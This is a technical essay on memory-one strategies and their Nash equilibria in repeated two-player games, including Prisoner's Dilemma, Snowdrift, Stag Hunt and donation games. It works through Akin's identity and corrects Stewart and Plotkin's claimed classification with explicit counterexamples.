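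A Grim player cannot recover even with a forgiving opponent, because it never cooperates again after defecting. The 2015 paper compares this to mutually assured destruction. It calls a good strategy for X stably good if p_cd, p_dc and p_dd are all positive. By its recovery theorem, when X plays such a strategy against a memory-one opponent Y, play returns to cc from every starting point if and only if q_cc = 1 and at least one of q_dc and q_dd is positive. Grim fails the last requirement and tit-for-tat meets it.

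A tit-for-tat player can therefore recover if its partner is more forgiving. Suppose X uses the complier (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11) and Y uses tit-for-tat. After Y defects by accident, the players alternate between cd and dc until X cooperates after one of Y's defections, which takes ten rounds on average from the first cd. Two compliers would take 5.5 rounds on average, while two tit-for-tat players would alternate until one of them made another mistake.

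Firm-but-fair has the same problem even though it always cooperates after mutual defection. If one of two such players defects once by mistake, the exploited player defects in the next round while the other cooperates, so they swap roles every round and never reach dd. Akin's proof shows that if two Nash-type players both have p_dd > 0, this alternation is the only way they can fail to recover, and it requires both to have p_cd = 0 and p_dc = 1. Win-stay lose-shift also has p_cd = 0, but its p_dc is 0, so two such players recover in two rounds even though the strategy isn't generous in Akin's sense.

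Y might also defect occasionally on purpose and rely on X's forgiveness. If Y does this regularly, its q_cc is below 1, and Y earns less than R against any good strategy. For example, if both players use the complier above, except that Y defects after 1 per cent of cc rounds, Y earns 2.987 and X earns 2.961. Y's defections lower its own payoff by 0.013 points per round and X's by three times as much, as the complier's payoff line requires.

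Akin's sense of "generous" overlaps with Stewart and Plotkin's (κ = R and χ > 0), but neither includes the other. With the conventional payoffs, both strategies in this table are good.

| p | χ | Generous in Akin's sense | Generous in Stewart and Plotkin's sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1/2, 1/4) | 0.41 | No, because p_cd = 0 | Yes |
| (1, 1/3, 0, 1/2) | −0.30 | Yes | No, because χ < 0 |

Akin's sense matters for recovery from mistakes, while Stewart and Plotkin's matters for robustness in evolving populations.

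The definition of "good" has also changed. In *Good Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Akin (2017) requires a good memory-one strategy to satisfy the two strict inequalities and to be generous, as he defines the term, so that good players who make mistakes return to cooperation. Tit-for-tat and Grim, which were good under the 2013 definition, no longer qualify. Win-stay lose-shift doesn't qualify either, whatever the payoffs, because its p_cd is 0.

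### Partner strategies

More recent papers usually call these strategies partners. Park and colleagues define a partner as a strategy that cooperates fully with itself and is a Nash equilibrium. For the donation game, they give the conditions p_cc = 1 and

p_cd ≤ 1 − (C/B)p_dc
p_cd ≤ 1 − [C/(B − C)]p_dd.

These are Akin's inequalities with the donation-game payoffs. Park and colleagues say that partners are what Akin calls good strategies, but their inequalities are not strict, so partners correspond to his Nash type. Generous tit-for-tat, for example, is a partner but is not good in Akin's sense.

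A higher benefit makes both conditions easier to meet. If p_cc = 1 and the other three probabilities are random, the chance of meeting both conditions is 46 per cent when B = 2C and 71 per cent when B = 3C.

Park and colleagues derived the conditions for the alternating game, in which players take turns and each sees the other's latest move before choosing. Without errors, the same memory-one strategies sustain cooperation in the alternating and simultaneous games. Errors reduce the set of partners in the alternating game from a three-dimensional set to a line segment, and all the remaining partners involve some randomness. For simultaneous moves with errors, the full set of partners was still unknown when they wrote, but it includes generous tit-for-tat and, if B/C is large enough, win-stay lose-shift.

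For strategies that react only to the opponent's last move, Glynatsi and colleagues give the partner condition in the donation game as p_C = 1 and p_D ≤ 1 − C/B, where the subscript of p is the opponent's last move. Setting p_cd = p_dd = g and p_dc = 1 in the conditions above gives the same limit. Glynatsi and colleagues also extend the partner condition to players who react to several of the opponent's past moves, again by finding a short list of opponents to test.

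Rivals, in contrast to partners, are strategies that never let an opponent earn more than they do. Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, write that no memory-one strategy is both a partner and a rival. This claim must assume that players sometimes make mistakes. Without mistakes, tit-for-tat is both under Akin's convention, because it earns R against itself and the same long-run payoff as any opponent.

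## Equilibria that defect or take turns

Memory-one strategies can also stabilize outcomes other than mutual cooperation. Always defect is an equilibrium in any Prisoner's Dilemma, although two players who use it earn only P. Two players can also take turns exploiting each other, and in some cases neither would gain by stopping.

Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy a self-defector if p_dd = 0, because two copies keep defecting once both have defected. A self-alternator has p_cd = 0 and p_dc = 1, so two copies that have made different moves swap them in every later round. Akin's identity gives the equilibrium conditions for both, by nearly the same steps as for self-cooperators.

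### Self-defectors

With p_dd = 0, the identity becomes

p_dc v_dc = (1 − p_cc)v_cc + (1 − p_cd)v_cd.

Two copies at dd earn P each, so the question is whether some opponent can earn more than P. The difference is

s_Y − P = (R − P)v_cc + (T − P)v_cd − (P − S)v_dc.

Multiplying this by p_dc and substituting the identity removes v_dc:

p_dc(s_Y − P) = v_cc[(R − P)p_dc − (P − S)(1 − p_cc)] + v_cd[(T − P)p_dc − (P − S)(1 − p_cd)].

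If p_dc > 0 and neither bracket is positive, no opponent can earn more than P. The conditions are therefore

(R − P)p_dc ≤ (P − S)(1 − p_cc)
(T − P)p_dc ≤ (P − S)(1 − p_cd).

If p_dc = 0, the equation does not limit s_Y. X then never cooperates again once it has defected. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, Y still can't average more than P if p_cc and p_cd are both below 1, because X eventually stops cooperating for good. The strict versions of the two inequalities guarantee this.

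A self-defector doesn't always have to defect. The other three probabilities have no effect on two copies at dd, but they determine what happens to an opponent who tries to start cooperation. Suppose Y cooperates in every round. Y loses P − S per round while it waits for X to cooperate, which takes 1/p_dc rounds on average. X then cooperates for 1/(1 − p_cc) rounds on average, and Y gains R − P in each of them. The first condition means that Y loses at least as much during the wait as it gains afterward.

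The second condition covers an opponent Y who plays (0, 0, 0, 1), cooperating only after mutual defection. Each time Y cooperates, it gives up P − S. With probability p_dc, X cooperates in the next round, and Y then collects T for 1/(1 − p_cd) rounds on average. When p_dc > 0, always cooperating earns Y more than P exactly when the first condition fails, and (0, 0, 0, 1) does so exactly when the second fails, so both conditions are necessary. With the conventional payoffs, the conditions are 2p_dc ≤ 1 − p_cc and 4p_dc ≤ 1 − p_cd, so X can cooperate with probability at most 1/4 after a round in which only Y cooperated.

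In Stewart and Plotkin's parameters the conditions become

λ ≥ χ(T − S) and λ ≥ χ(T + S − 2P).

The corresponding inequalities in their preprint have the sign reversed and a payoff mislabelled, but the final conditions on the probabilities are right. Extortion strategies are self-defectors with λ = 0 and χ > 0, so they always fail the first condition. An extortioner needs an opponent who gains by cooperating, and such an opponent earns more than P.

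### Self-alternators

Two self-alternators that have fallen into step earn S and T in turn, or (T + S)/2 per round. With p_cd = 0 and p_dc = 1, the identity gives

v_cd − v_dc = p_dd v_dd − (1 − p_cc)v_cc.

Y's payoff from uneven rounds is T v_cd + S v_dc, which equals (T + S)/2 times the share of uneven rounds plus (T − S)/2 times v_cd − v_dc. Substituting the identity, and writing the share of uneven rounds as 1 − v_cc − v_dd, gives

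s_Y − (T + S)/2 = v_cc[(T − S)p_cc/2 − (T − R)] + v_dd[P − (T + S)/2 + (T − S)p_dd/2].

So no opponent earns more than (T + S)/2 if

p_cc ≤ 2(T − R)/(T − S)
p_dd ≤ (T + S − 2P)/(T − S).

The brackets are Y's net gains from two ways of departing from the alternation. If Y cooperates when it is its turn to defect, it gets R rather than T, a loss of T − R. X would normally defect in the next round, but after cc it cooperates with probability p_cc, which lets Y get T again in a round when it was due to get S. Being one turn ahead in the alternation is worth (T − S)/2. If Y instead defects when it should cooperate, it gains P − S. With probability 1 − p_dd, X then defects when it was due to cooperate, which puts Y one turn behind.

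The test opponents are now always cooperate and always defect. Always cooperate earns more than (T + S)/2 exactly when p_cc is above its limit, and always defect does so exactly when p_dd is above its limit. With the conventional payoffs, the limits are 0.8 for p_cc and 0.6 for p_dd, and two self-alternators earn 2.5 each, compared with 3 each for mutual cooperation.

The self-alternators form a two-dimensional set because only p_cc and p_dd are free. Where κ is defined, they satisfy λ = (1 − χ)(κ − (S + T)/2).

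### When taking turns pays best

The two players together receive 2R in a cc round, T + S in an uneven round and 2P in a dd round. If T + S > 2R, the total is highest when every round is uneven, and the players split it equally by taking turns to defect. In the Snowdrift story, this happens when a second shoveller puts in more effort than they save the first. For games where R > P, *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) gives the larger of R and (T + S)/2 as the highest average payoff that both players can get.

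In such a Snowdrift game, every self-alternator meets both conditions. The limit on p_dd is above 1 because S > P, and the limit on p_cc is above 1 because T + S > 2R. No self-defector is an equilibrium in any Snowdrift game, because a player who always cooperates earns at least S, which is more than P.

The table applies the conditions to five sets of payoffs. The last four come from simulations in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), which also lists the equilibrium conditions for general two-by-two games.

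| Game | R, S, T, P | Self-cooperators | Self-defectors | Self-alternators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 0, 5, 1 | Some | Some | p_cc ≤ 0.8, p_dd ≤ 0.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, T + S < 2P | 4, 0, 5, 3 | Some | Some | None |
| Snowdrift, T + S < 2R | 3, 0, 4, −1 | Some | None | p_cc ≤ 0.5 |
| Snowdrift, T + S > 2R | 3, 0, 9, −1 | Some | None | All |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 0, 3, 2 | All | Some | None |

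In the second row, alternating earns 2.5, which is less than P, so a player does better by always defecting. In the Stag Hunt, R is the highest payoff, so no player can earn more than a self-cooperator earns against itself. The fourth row includes inefficient equilibria as well as efficient ones. For example, the self-cooperator (1, 0, 1/4, 1/4) holds every opponent to 3, although the players could earn 4.5 each by taking turns.

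The conditions do not address how two players begin to alternate. Two copies of a strategy that open with the same move start at cc or dd, and they cannot alternate until their moves differ. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* describes a strategy called SWAP, (1/2, 0, 1, 1/2), that solves this by tossing a coin after cc or dd. The two tosses differ half the time, so two SWAP players need two rounds on average to start alternating.

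Two copies of any of the four deterministic self-alternators never start alternating from cc or dd. Two copies of (1, 0, 1, 1) that start at cc stay there, two copies of (0, 0, 1, 0) settle at dd, and two copies of (0, 0, 1, 1) switch between cc and dd forever. Two copies of the fourth, tit-for-tat, stay at whichever of cc and dd they start from. But any two different strategies from the first three do start alternating. After cc, for example, (1, 0, 1, 1) cooperates and (0, 0, 1, 1) defects.

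This fits the simulations in *Generosity Pays in the Presence of Direct Reciprocity* (Martinez-Vaquero, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2012), which limited populations to the 16 deterministic strategies, with rare errors. In Snowdrift games where alternating earns more than R, nearly all the lasting populations were mixtures, and one common mixture consisted of these three self-alternators. In another, players kept fixed roles, with one earning S and the other T in every round.

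Pairs of learners behave similarly. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* simulated players who try small random changes to a memory-one strategy and keep those that raise their own payoff. In the Snowdrift game with T = 9, two learners earned close to the maximum on average, though one often earned more than the other. With T = 4, where mutual cooperation pays best, they did relatively badly.

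### The donation game

Stewart and Plotkin give three sets of evolutionarily robust strategies for the donation game. When selection is strong and the population is very large, their definition of robustness matches that of a Nash equilibrium. But they list only strategies that satisfy the inequalities strictly, so any mutant of a different type does worse than the residents.

| Type | Fixed entries | Conditions | Payoff between copies |
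|---|---|---|---|
| Self-cooperators | p_cc = 1 | p_dc < (B/C)(1 − p_cd), p_dd < (B/C − 1)(1 − p_cd) | B − C |
| Self-defectors | p_dd = 0 | p_cc < 1 − (B/C − 1)p_dc, p_cd < 1 − (B/C)p_dc | 0 |
| Self-alternators | p_cd = 0, p_dc = 1 | p_cc < 2C/(B + C), p_dd < (B − C)/(B + C) | (B − C)/2 |

The conditions depend only on the ratio B/C. A higher ratio relaxes both conditions on self-cooperators and tightens both conditions on self-defectors. For self-alternators, it relaxes the limit on p_dd but tightens the limit on p_cc.

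At B = 3 and C = 1, the payoffs between copies are 2, 0 and 1, and the conditions become

- p_dc < 3(1 − p_cd) and p_dd < 2(1 − p_cd) for self-cooperators
- p_cc < 1 − 2p_dc and p_cd < 1 − 3p_dc for self-defectors
- p_cc < 1/2 and p_dd < 1/2 for self-alternators.

Here is one strategy of each type, with the payoffs of the two opponents that test it.

| Strategy | Payoff between copies | First test opponent | Second test opponent |
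|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1/2, 1, 1/2) | 2 | Always defect earns 1.5 | (0, 1, 1, 1) earns 1.8 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/8, 0) | 0 | Always cooperate earns −0.4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) earns −0.11 |
| (1/4, 0, 1, 1/4) | 1 | Always cooperate earns 0.71 | Always defect earns 0.6 |

In each row, both test opponents earn less than a copy would, so no opponent of any kind can earn more than the copy. Stewart and Plotkin also checked the three regions numerically for the conventional payoffs, by playing each strategy from a fine grid against a million random opponents.

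All three strategies are equilibria of the same game, even though one gives twice the payoff of another and the third gives a payoff of zero. Both players at dd would prefer cc, but neither can get there by changing strategy alone. Knowing which strategies are equilibria also does little to predict where players will end up. When *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* started two selfish learners from random strategies in the donation game with B = 2 and C = 1, they finished at mutual defection about 94 per cent of the time and at mutual cooperation about 6 per cent. Pairs that started from always defect never left it.

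### Equalizers

At B = 3 and C = 1, SWAP has p_cc = p_dd = 1/2, which puts both values exactly at their limits for self-alternators. Both brackets in the payoff equation are then zero, so Y earns 1 whatever it does, and SWAP is an equalizer with κ = 1.

Most equalizers belong to none of the three types. In terms of the probabilities, they are the strategies other than Repeat that satisfy

(R − P)p_cd = (T − P)p_cc − (T − R)(1 + p_dd)
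(R − P)p_dc = (P − S)(1 − p_cc) + (R − S)p_dd.

Repeat also solves both equations, but it does not fix either player's payoff. Two players who use the same equalizer each earn κ, and a player who switches to any other strategy still earns κ, so every equalizer is an equilibrium. *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity* counts equalizers as a separate class for this reason. The paper also proves that an equalizer still fixes the payoff of an opponent who sees its move before choosing. Without discounting, this follows from Akin's identity, which allows Y's move to depend on anything.

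The same indifference makes it hard for equalizers to stay established in a population. Suppose everyone uses SWAP at B = 3 and C = 1, and a constant defector appears. The defector earns 1 from each resident, which is what the residents earn from each other. A resident who meets the defector earns −1/3, but the defector loses nothing by defecting. A robust self-cooperator, by contrast, would hold the defector's payoff below the residents' payoff. Stewart and Plotkin point out that equalizers are neutral towards every invader, so populations soon drift away from them. In their simulations, populations spent less than 0.01 per cent of their time at equalizers.

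### Strategies of more than one type

Tit-for-tat has p_cc = 1, p_dd = 0, p_cd = 0 and p_dc = 1, so it belongs to all three types. Grim is both a self-cooperator and a self-defector, and firm-but-fair, (1, 0, 1, 1), is both a self-cooperator and a self-alternator. Two copies of a strategy that belongs to several types can get stuck in any of the corresponding patterns of play, so whether the strategy is an equilibrium depends on what determines which pattern they reach.

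If the opening moves determine which pattern the players settle into, as in Akin's treatment, the conditions for that pattern apply. Tit-for-tat and Grim are equilibria if they open with cooperation, as the last section showed. In the donation game with B = 3 and C = 1, two tit-for-tat players who open with defection earn 0, but always cooperate would earn 2 against tit-for-tat, so tit-for-tat fails the test for self-defectors. It also fails as a self-alternator, because its p_cc of 1 exceeds the limit of 1/2. Grim passes if it opens with defection, because it is then the same as always defect.

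Under Stewart and Plotkin's convention of vanishing errors, players move between the patterns and the payoff is an average. The results below are for B = 3 and C = 1.

| Strategy | Long-run play between copies | Each copy earns | Always cooperate earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1/4 at cc, 1/4 at dd, 1/2 alternating | 1 | 2 |
| Firm-but-fair | 1/2 at cc, 1/2 alternating | 1.5 | 2 |
| Grim | All at dd | 0 | 0 |

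Stewart and Plotkin argue that no strategy of more than one type can be robust. Such a strategy's payoff against itself is a mixture of what the pure types earn, so they say that whichever pure type earns more can invade. They are right about tit-for-tat and firm-but-fair here, since a constant cooperator does better against either strategy than a copy of it would.

But the argument fails for Grim. To reach cc, an opponent has to be cooperating at the moment when the Grim player slips into cooperation, and it earns S in almost every round until then. Suppose each player slips with a small probability ε per round. Against always cooperate, play moves from dc to cc with probability about ε, and leaves cc with probability about 2ε because a slip by either player ends it. Two thirds of rounds are therefore dc and one third are cc, which gives the cooperator

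(R + 2S)/3 = (B − 3C)/3.

An opponent who cooperates less often while waiting for Grim to cooperate again gets a payoff between a constant cooperator's and 0, and one who doesn't keep cooperating at cc gets at most 0. So under vanishing errors, Grim is an equilibrium of the donation game whenever B ≤ 3C. With B = 2 and C = 1, a constant cooperator earns −1/3 against Grim, while Grim earns 0 against itself. With B = 4 and C = 1, the cooperator earns 1/3, so Grim is not an equilibrium.

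## Whether the list of equilibria is complete

Besides their treatment of Grim, Stewart and Plotkin claim that in any two-by-two game, an evolutionarily robust memory-one strategy must be a self-cooperator, a self-defector, a self-alternator or an equalizer, though the main text of their paper leaves out equalizers. Under strong selection, they define robustness by the same inequality that defines a Nash equilibrium, so this is also a claim about which equilibria exist.

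As stated, the claim is false. But the exceptions fall into a few recognizable groups, and most of the list survives.

### The argument for four types

Suppose that every resident of a population uses a strategy with p_cc < 1 and p_dd > 0, which is neither a self-cooperator nor a self-defector. Stewart and Plotkin introduce a mutant with the same φ, χ, p_cd and p_dc, but with κ higher by a small amount η. This raises p_cc and p_dd by φ(1 − χ)η each. Let u be the share of uneven rounds between two residents, and u + rη the share when the mutant plays a resident. For small η, the payoff equation then gives the mutant an advantage over the residents of

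η [χ(1 − u)/(1 + χ) − λr/(1 − χ)].

If the bracket is positive, the mutant can invade. If it is negative, a mutant with a lower κ can invade instead, because its η is also negative and its advantage is therefore positive. Stewart and Plotkin conclude that some mutant can always invade unless both terms in the bracket are zero, which happens for self-alternators (u = 1 and r = 0) and equalizers (χ = λ = 0).

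For strategies with p_cc = 1 or p_dd = 0, Stewart and Plotkin change λ instead of κ. By the same reasoning, some mutant can invade unless two residents playing each other have no uneven rounds or the residents are equalizers. Three kinds of strategy can avoid uneven rounds: self-cooperators, self-defectors, and strategies with p_cc = 0 and p_dd = 1, whose copies switch together between cc and dd. Stewart and Plotkin discard the switching strategies because, they say, a change in κ has already ruled them out.

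This argument has two gaps. First, the terms in the bracket can cancel each other even if neither is zero. Second, probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1, so a strategy at the edge of the strategy space may have room to change in only one direction. Stewart and Plotkin discuss the edges and say that a small reduction in φ makes room for the change in κ. But reducing φ itself affects the payoff, and that effect does not change sign when η does.

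### An exact test

A more reliable method is to work out the best reply to p directly. An opponent Y who faces p has a decision problem with four states, one for each outcome of the last round. Let x be the probability that X cooperates next, which is p_cc, p_cd, p_dc or p_dd depending on the state. If Y cooperates, it gets R with probability x (outcome cc) and S otherwise (outcome dc). If Y defects, it gets T with probability x (outcome cd) and P otherwise (outcome dd).

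Let g be the highest long-run average that Y can achieve, and assume that g is the same from every starting outcome, as it is in the examples below. Let w_cc, w_cd, w_dc and w_dd measure how good Y's prospects are after each outcome, relative to one another. For each outcome, g plus the corresponding w equals the larger of these two values:

- x(R + w_cc) + (1 − x)(S + w_dc) if Y cooperates
- x(T + w_cd) + (1 − x)(P + w_dd) if Y defects.

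Subtracting the second expression from the first gives Y's gain from cooperating:

G(x) = x(R + w_cc − T − w_cd) + (1 − x)(S + w_dc − P − w_dd).

Y should cooperate if G(x) is positive and defect if it is negative. If G(x) is zero, both moves and any mixture of them are equally good. The strategy p is a symmetric equilibrium exactly when its choices follow this rule after every outcome that keeps recurring when p plays itself. After cd, for example, X cooperates with probability p_cd, while a copy of p in Y's position cooperates with probability p_dc. So if cd recurs, p_dc must be a best choice for Y at x = p_cd.

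After outcomes that don't recur, p can make moves that would be foolish for Y. Self-cooperators have so much freedom because cc is the only outcome that recurs when they play themselves.

The test also has a finite version. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* cites a result by Levínský, Neyman and Zelený which implies that some deterministic memory-one strategy is always a best reply to a memory-one strategy. So p is an equilibrium if none of the 16 deterministic strategies earns more against p than p earns against itself.

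### A biased coin in the Snowdrift game

Take a Snowdrift game with T = 5, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, and let X cooperate with probability 1/3 in every round, whatever has happened:

p = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

In any round, Y can expect 3/3 + 2/3 = 5/3 from cooperating and 5/3 + 0 = 5/3 from defecting. Every opponent, including a copy of p, therefore earns 5/3, so p is an equilibrium. But it has χ = −1/7, κ = 1 and λ = −12/7, so it is not an equalizer in Stewart and Plotkin's sense. It doesn't belong to the other three types either.

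The coordinates are consistent with a strategy that fixes Y's payoff, although they look wrong for one. If Y cooperates in a share y of rounds, then X earns 4y + 1/3 and the share of uneven rounds is (1 + y)/3. As y rises, both increase, and the χ and λ terms in the payoff equation change Y's payoff by equal amounts in opposite directions, so it stays at 5/3.

The mutant argument fails because of the same cancellation. Between two copies of p, the share of uneven rounds is 4/9. If a mutant's κ is higher by η, this share rises by 5η/81, and the two terms in the bracket are −5/54 and +5/54. A mutant with a different λ also gains nothing, since every opponent earns exactly 5/3.

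This strategy is the mixed equilibrium of the one-round game, repeated forever. Every Snowdrift game has one, with a probability of cooperating equal to

(S − P)/(S − P + T − R).

The same formula works for a Stag Hunt. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, it gives 2/3, and every opponent earns 8/3. In a Prisoner's Dilemma there is no such strategy because defecting always gives a higher payoff in a single round.

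Defining "equalizer" as any strategy that fixes the opponent's payoff would repair this part of the claim, because the term would then include these strategies. It would not help with the next two examples, where different opponents earn different amounts.

### A strategy near win-stay lose-shift

In the donation game with B = 3 and C = 1, win-stay lose-shift is good in Akin's sense. Suppose X plays it with one change, defecting with a small probability m after mutual cooperation:

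p = (1 − m, 0, 0, 1).

The two replies that matter here are win-stay lose-shift, which cooperates after cc, and (0, 0, 0, 1), which defects after cc but is otherwise the same. Play against either one repeats in a cycle.

| Y's strategy | One cycle | Y's total in a cycle | Average length | Y's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | cc for 1/m rounds on average, then dc, then dd | 2/m − 1 | 1/m + 2 | (2 − m)/(1 + 2m) |
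| (0, 0, 0, 1) | cc, then cd with probability 1 − m, then dd | 5 − 3m | 3 − m | (5 − 3m)/(3 − m) |

If m = 0, cooperating after cc earns 2 and defecting earns 5/3. If m = 0.2, cooperating earns 1.29 and defecting earns 1.57, because X is now too likely to defect anyway. The two payoffs are equal when

7m² − 12m + 1 = 0,

which has one solution between 0 and 1, m ≈ 0.088. At this value both replies earn 1.626. A copy of p mixes the two, so it also earns 1.626.

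To check that nothing does better, set w_cc = 0. The cycle then gives w_dd = 2 − g = 0.37 and w_cd = w_dc = 2 − 2g = −1.25. From these,

G(0) = −2.63 and G(1) = 0.25.

After an uneven round, X is certain to defect, and Y would lose 2.63 by cooperating. After dd, X is certain to cooperate, and Y would lose 0.25 by defecting. Y's gain from cooperating is linear in x, the probability that X cooperates, and is zero at x = 0.912. This is exactly 1 − m, the probability that X cooperates after cc, so Y is indifferent there. Everything p does is therefore optimal, so p is an equilibrium. Always defect earns only 1.5 against it.

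This p belongs to none of the four types. It has p_cc < 1, p_dd = 1 and p_dc = 0, and it doesn't fix Y's payoff. The mutant argument fails because three of the four probabilities are already at 0 or 1. Raising κ would push p_dd above 1. Lowering κ reduces p_cc, which doesn't change the mutant's payoff, and p_dd, which lowers it. Raising λ would push p_cd and p_dc below 0, while lowering λ makes the mutant cooperate after uneven rounds, which lowers its payoff a lot.

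The example is not a peculiarity of these payoffs. In the donation game, a strategy of this form is an equilibrium whenever B > 2C, the condition for win-stay lose-shift to be good, and m is the smaller solution of

(2B + C)m² − 4Bm + B − 2C = 0.

As B/C grows, m rises towards 0.29.

But a population of such players would not last. At B = 3 and C = 1, a win-stay lose-shift mutant earns 1.626 against residents, the same as residents earn from each other. It earns 2 from other mutants, while a resident earns 1.93 from a mutant. With payoffs totalled over the whole population, mutants do better than residents once there are more than five of them, whatever the population size. So this strategy is an equilibrium and satisfies the inequality that Stewart and Plotkin use in their proof, but it isn't robust in the ordinary sense.

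### Switching together in a Stag Hunt

The third example does not have this weakness. In the Stag Hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, let X play

p = (0, 0.1, 0.9, 1).

After cc, two copies of p both defect, and after dd they both cooperate. Their payoffs therefore alternate between 4 and 2 forever, for an average of 3 each. If a mistake produces an uneven round, they return to the cycle within a few rounds.

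Akin's identity shows that no opponent can do better. For this strategy, it reads

v_cc + 0.9v_cd = 0.9v_dc + v_dd.

Y's payoff differs from 3 by +1 in cc, 0 in cd, −3 in dc and −1 in dd, so

s_Y − 3 = v_cc − 3v_dc − v_dd = −0.9v_cd − 2.1v_dc.

The right side is never positive, and it is zero only if there are no uneven rounds. Y can earn 3 only by switching in step with X. Always defect earns 2.53 and always cooperate earns 1.89, even though mutual cooperation would give both players 4.

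The decision problem shows how much Y loses by each departure from the cycle. If Y defects after dd, it gets 3 instead of 4, and its later prospects are the same as if it had cooperated, so it loses 1. If it cooperates after cc, it gets 0 instead of 2 and is in a slightly worse position afterwards, so it loses 7/3.

Here κ cannot change unless φ also falls. A mutant with a higher κ keeps p_dd at 1 but has a positive p_cc, and one with a lower κ keeps p_cc at 0 but has p_dd below 1. For small η, the mutant (η, 0.1, 0.9, 1) earns about 3 − 4.3η against p, and (0, 0.1, 0.9, 1 − η) earns about 3 − 4η. Both lose, because either change introduces uneven rounds where there were none. When Stewart and Plotkin reverse the sign of η, they assume that if one direction is harmful, the other must be beneficial.

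The values 0.1 and 0.9 are not special. For any strategy with p_cc = 0 and p_dd = 1 in a game with R > P, the same substitution gives

s_Y − (R + P)/2 = v_cd[T − R + (R − P)p_cd/2] + v_dc[S − (R + P)/2 + (R − P)p_dc/2].

So no opponent can earn more than (R + P)/2 if

p_cd ≤ 2(R − T)/(R − P)
p_dc ≤ (R + P − 2S)/(R − P).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game, T > R, so the limit on p_cd is negative and no strategy qualifies. A constant defector would beat any of them. In a Stag Hunt, the limit on p_dc is always above 1, so only the limit on p_cd can rule out strategies. With the payoffs above, that limit is 1, so every pair (p_cd, p_dc) is allowed except (0, 1) and (1, 0), where two copies of the strategy can get stuck in uneven rounds. If T were 3.5 instead of 3, p_cd could be at most 1/2.

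### A corrected list

The decision problem can also replace the mutant argument for finding all the equilibria. When a strategy plays itself, only a few sets of outcomes can recur. For example, play can't keep returning to cc, cd and dc while avoiding dd. If p_cc is below 1, the players sometimes defect together after cc, and if p_cc is 1, play never leaves cc. For the same reason, play can't keep returning to dd, cd and dc while avoiding cc.

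Suppose instead that all four outcomes recur. If p randomizes after some outcome, a copy of p must be indifferent there, so G must be zero at the corresponding x. G is a straight line, so if it is not zero everywhere, it is zero at one value of x at most, and every entry of p is 0, 1 or that value. The value is then the only unknown and must satisfy one equation, so the solutions are isolated points except for special payoffs. The biased coin has the pattern (x, x, x, x), and the strategy near win-stay lose-shift has the pattern (x, 0, 0, 1). If G is zero everywhere, p is an equalizer.

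| Long-run play between copies | Strategies | Dimensions of the set |
|---|---|---|
| cc | Self-cooperators | 3 |
| dd | Self-defectors | 3 |
| cd and dc in turn | Self-alternators | 2 |
| cc and dd in turn | p_cc = 0 and p_dd = 1 | 2 |
| All four outcomes, with G zero everywhere | Equalizers | 2 |
| All four outcomes, with G zero at one x | Isolated points | 0 |

The dimensions are those of the sets where equilibria exist for the given payoffs. Some equalizers, such as those with p_cc = 1, also belong to another row.

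Two players who have made different moves can also keep repeating them, which happens if p_cd = 1 and p_dc = 0. Stewart and Plotkin correctly reject such strategies unless S = T. If T > S, a constant defector can keep the better role forever and earn T, while two copies of the strategy playing each other average only (S + T)/2. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* reaches the same conclusion about the strategy (1/2, 1, 0, 1/2), which it calls HOLD. In Snowdrift games where taking turns gives the highest payoff, HOLD is an equilibrium only if S = T.

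Stewart and Plotkin's list is complete apart from isolated points for most payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game. In the Stag Hunt, it also lacks a family of equilibria as large as the family of self-alternators. The conditions within each of the original types are unaffected, because they come directly from limits on what an opponent can earn.

The isolated points matter little in simulations with random mutants. If a mutant's four probabilities are drawn uniformly, p_cc is at least 0.99 one time in a hundred. One time in ten thousand, p_cd is within 0.01 of 0 and p_dc is within 0.01 of 1, as in a particular self-alternating pattern. But all four probabilities are within 0.01 of 1/3 only about once in six million draws, and a mutant never lands exactly on that point. Stewart and Plotkin's numerical check also covered only a Prisoner's Dilemma, so it could not have found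 the strategies that switch between cc and dd.

### How later papers describe the result

Later papers repeat the original claim without these exceptions. In *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, Stewart and Plotkin (2016) write that the coordinate system enabled them to "fully characterize all memory-1 Nash equilibria" of infinitely repeated two-player games. In *Evolutionary consequences of behavioral diversity*, Stewart, Parsons and Plotkin (2016) say that two-choice games have only three qualitatively distinct types of robust strategy.

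Park and colleagues also credit Stewart and Plotkin with describing every memory-one equilibrium of the simultaneous game. They work with the donation game, where the strategy near win-stay lose-shift is a counterexample to that claim whenever B > 2C. Their own classification is for the alternating game without errors, and they prove it differently. They show that every memory-one equilibrium of that game is a partner, a defector (their term for a self-defector that is an equilibrium) or an equalizer.

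The alternating game is easier because Y has less to keep track of. X's next move depends on X's latest move and the move Y is about to make, so Y's previous move no longer matters. This reduces the four states to two and leaves Y only four deterministic rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and its opposite. Park and colleagues show that one of these is always a best reply. With so few cases, they don't need to rely on small mutations.

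### A complete result for reactive strategies

*Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, June 2026) also proves a complete classification for strategies that react only to the opponent's last move, in additive games with any finite number of actions. A game is additive if each player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends only on their own action and a part that depends only on the opponent's, as in the donation game.

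Their theorem gives one class of equilibrium for each non-empty set of actions. A reactive strategy p is an equilibrium exactly when some set of actions, S, meets these conditions. (Here S is a set, not the sucker's payoff.)

- In reply to any action in S, p uses only actions in S. If the opening moves affect long-run play, they must lead to actions in S.
- Opponents who always play the same action in S all earn the same amount against p, whichever action it is.
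- An opponent who always plays an action outside S earns no more than that.

If more than one set meets the conditions, the smallest one determines the class. This set contains exactly the actions that two copies of p use against each other in the long run.

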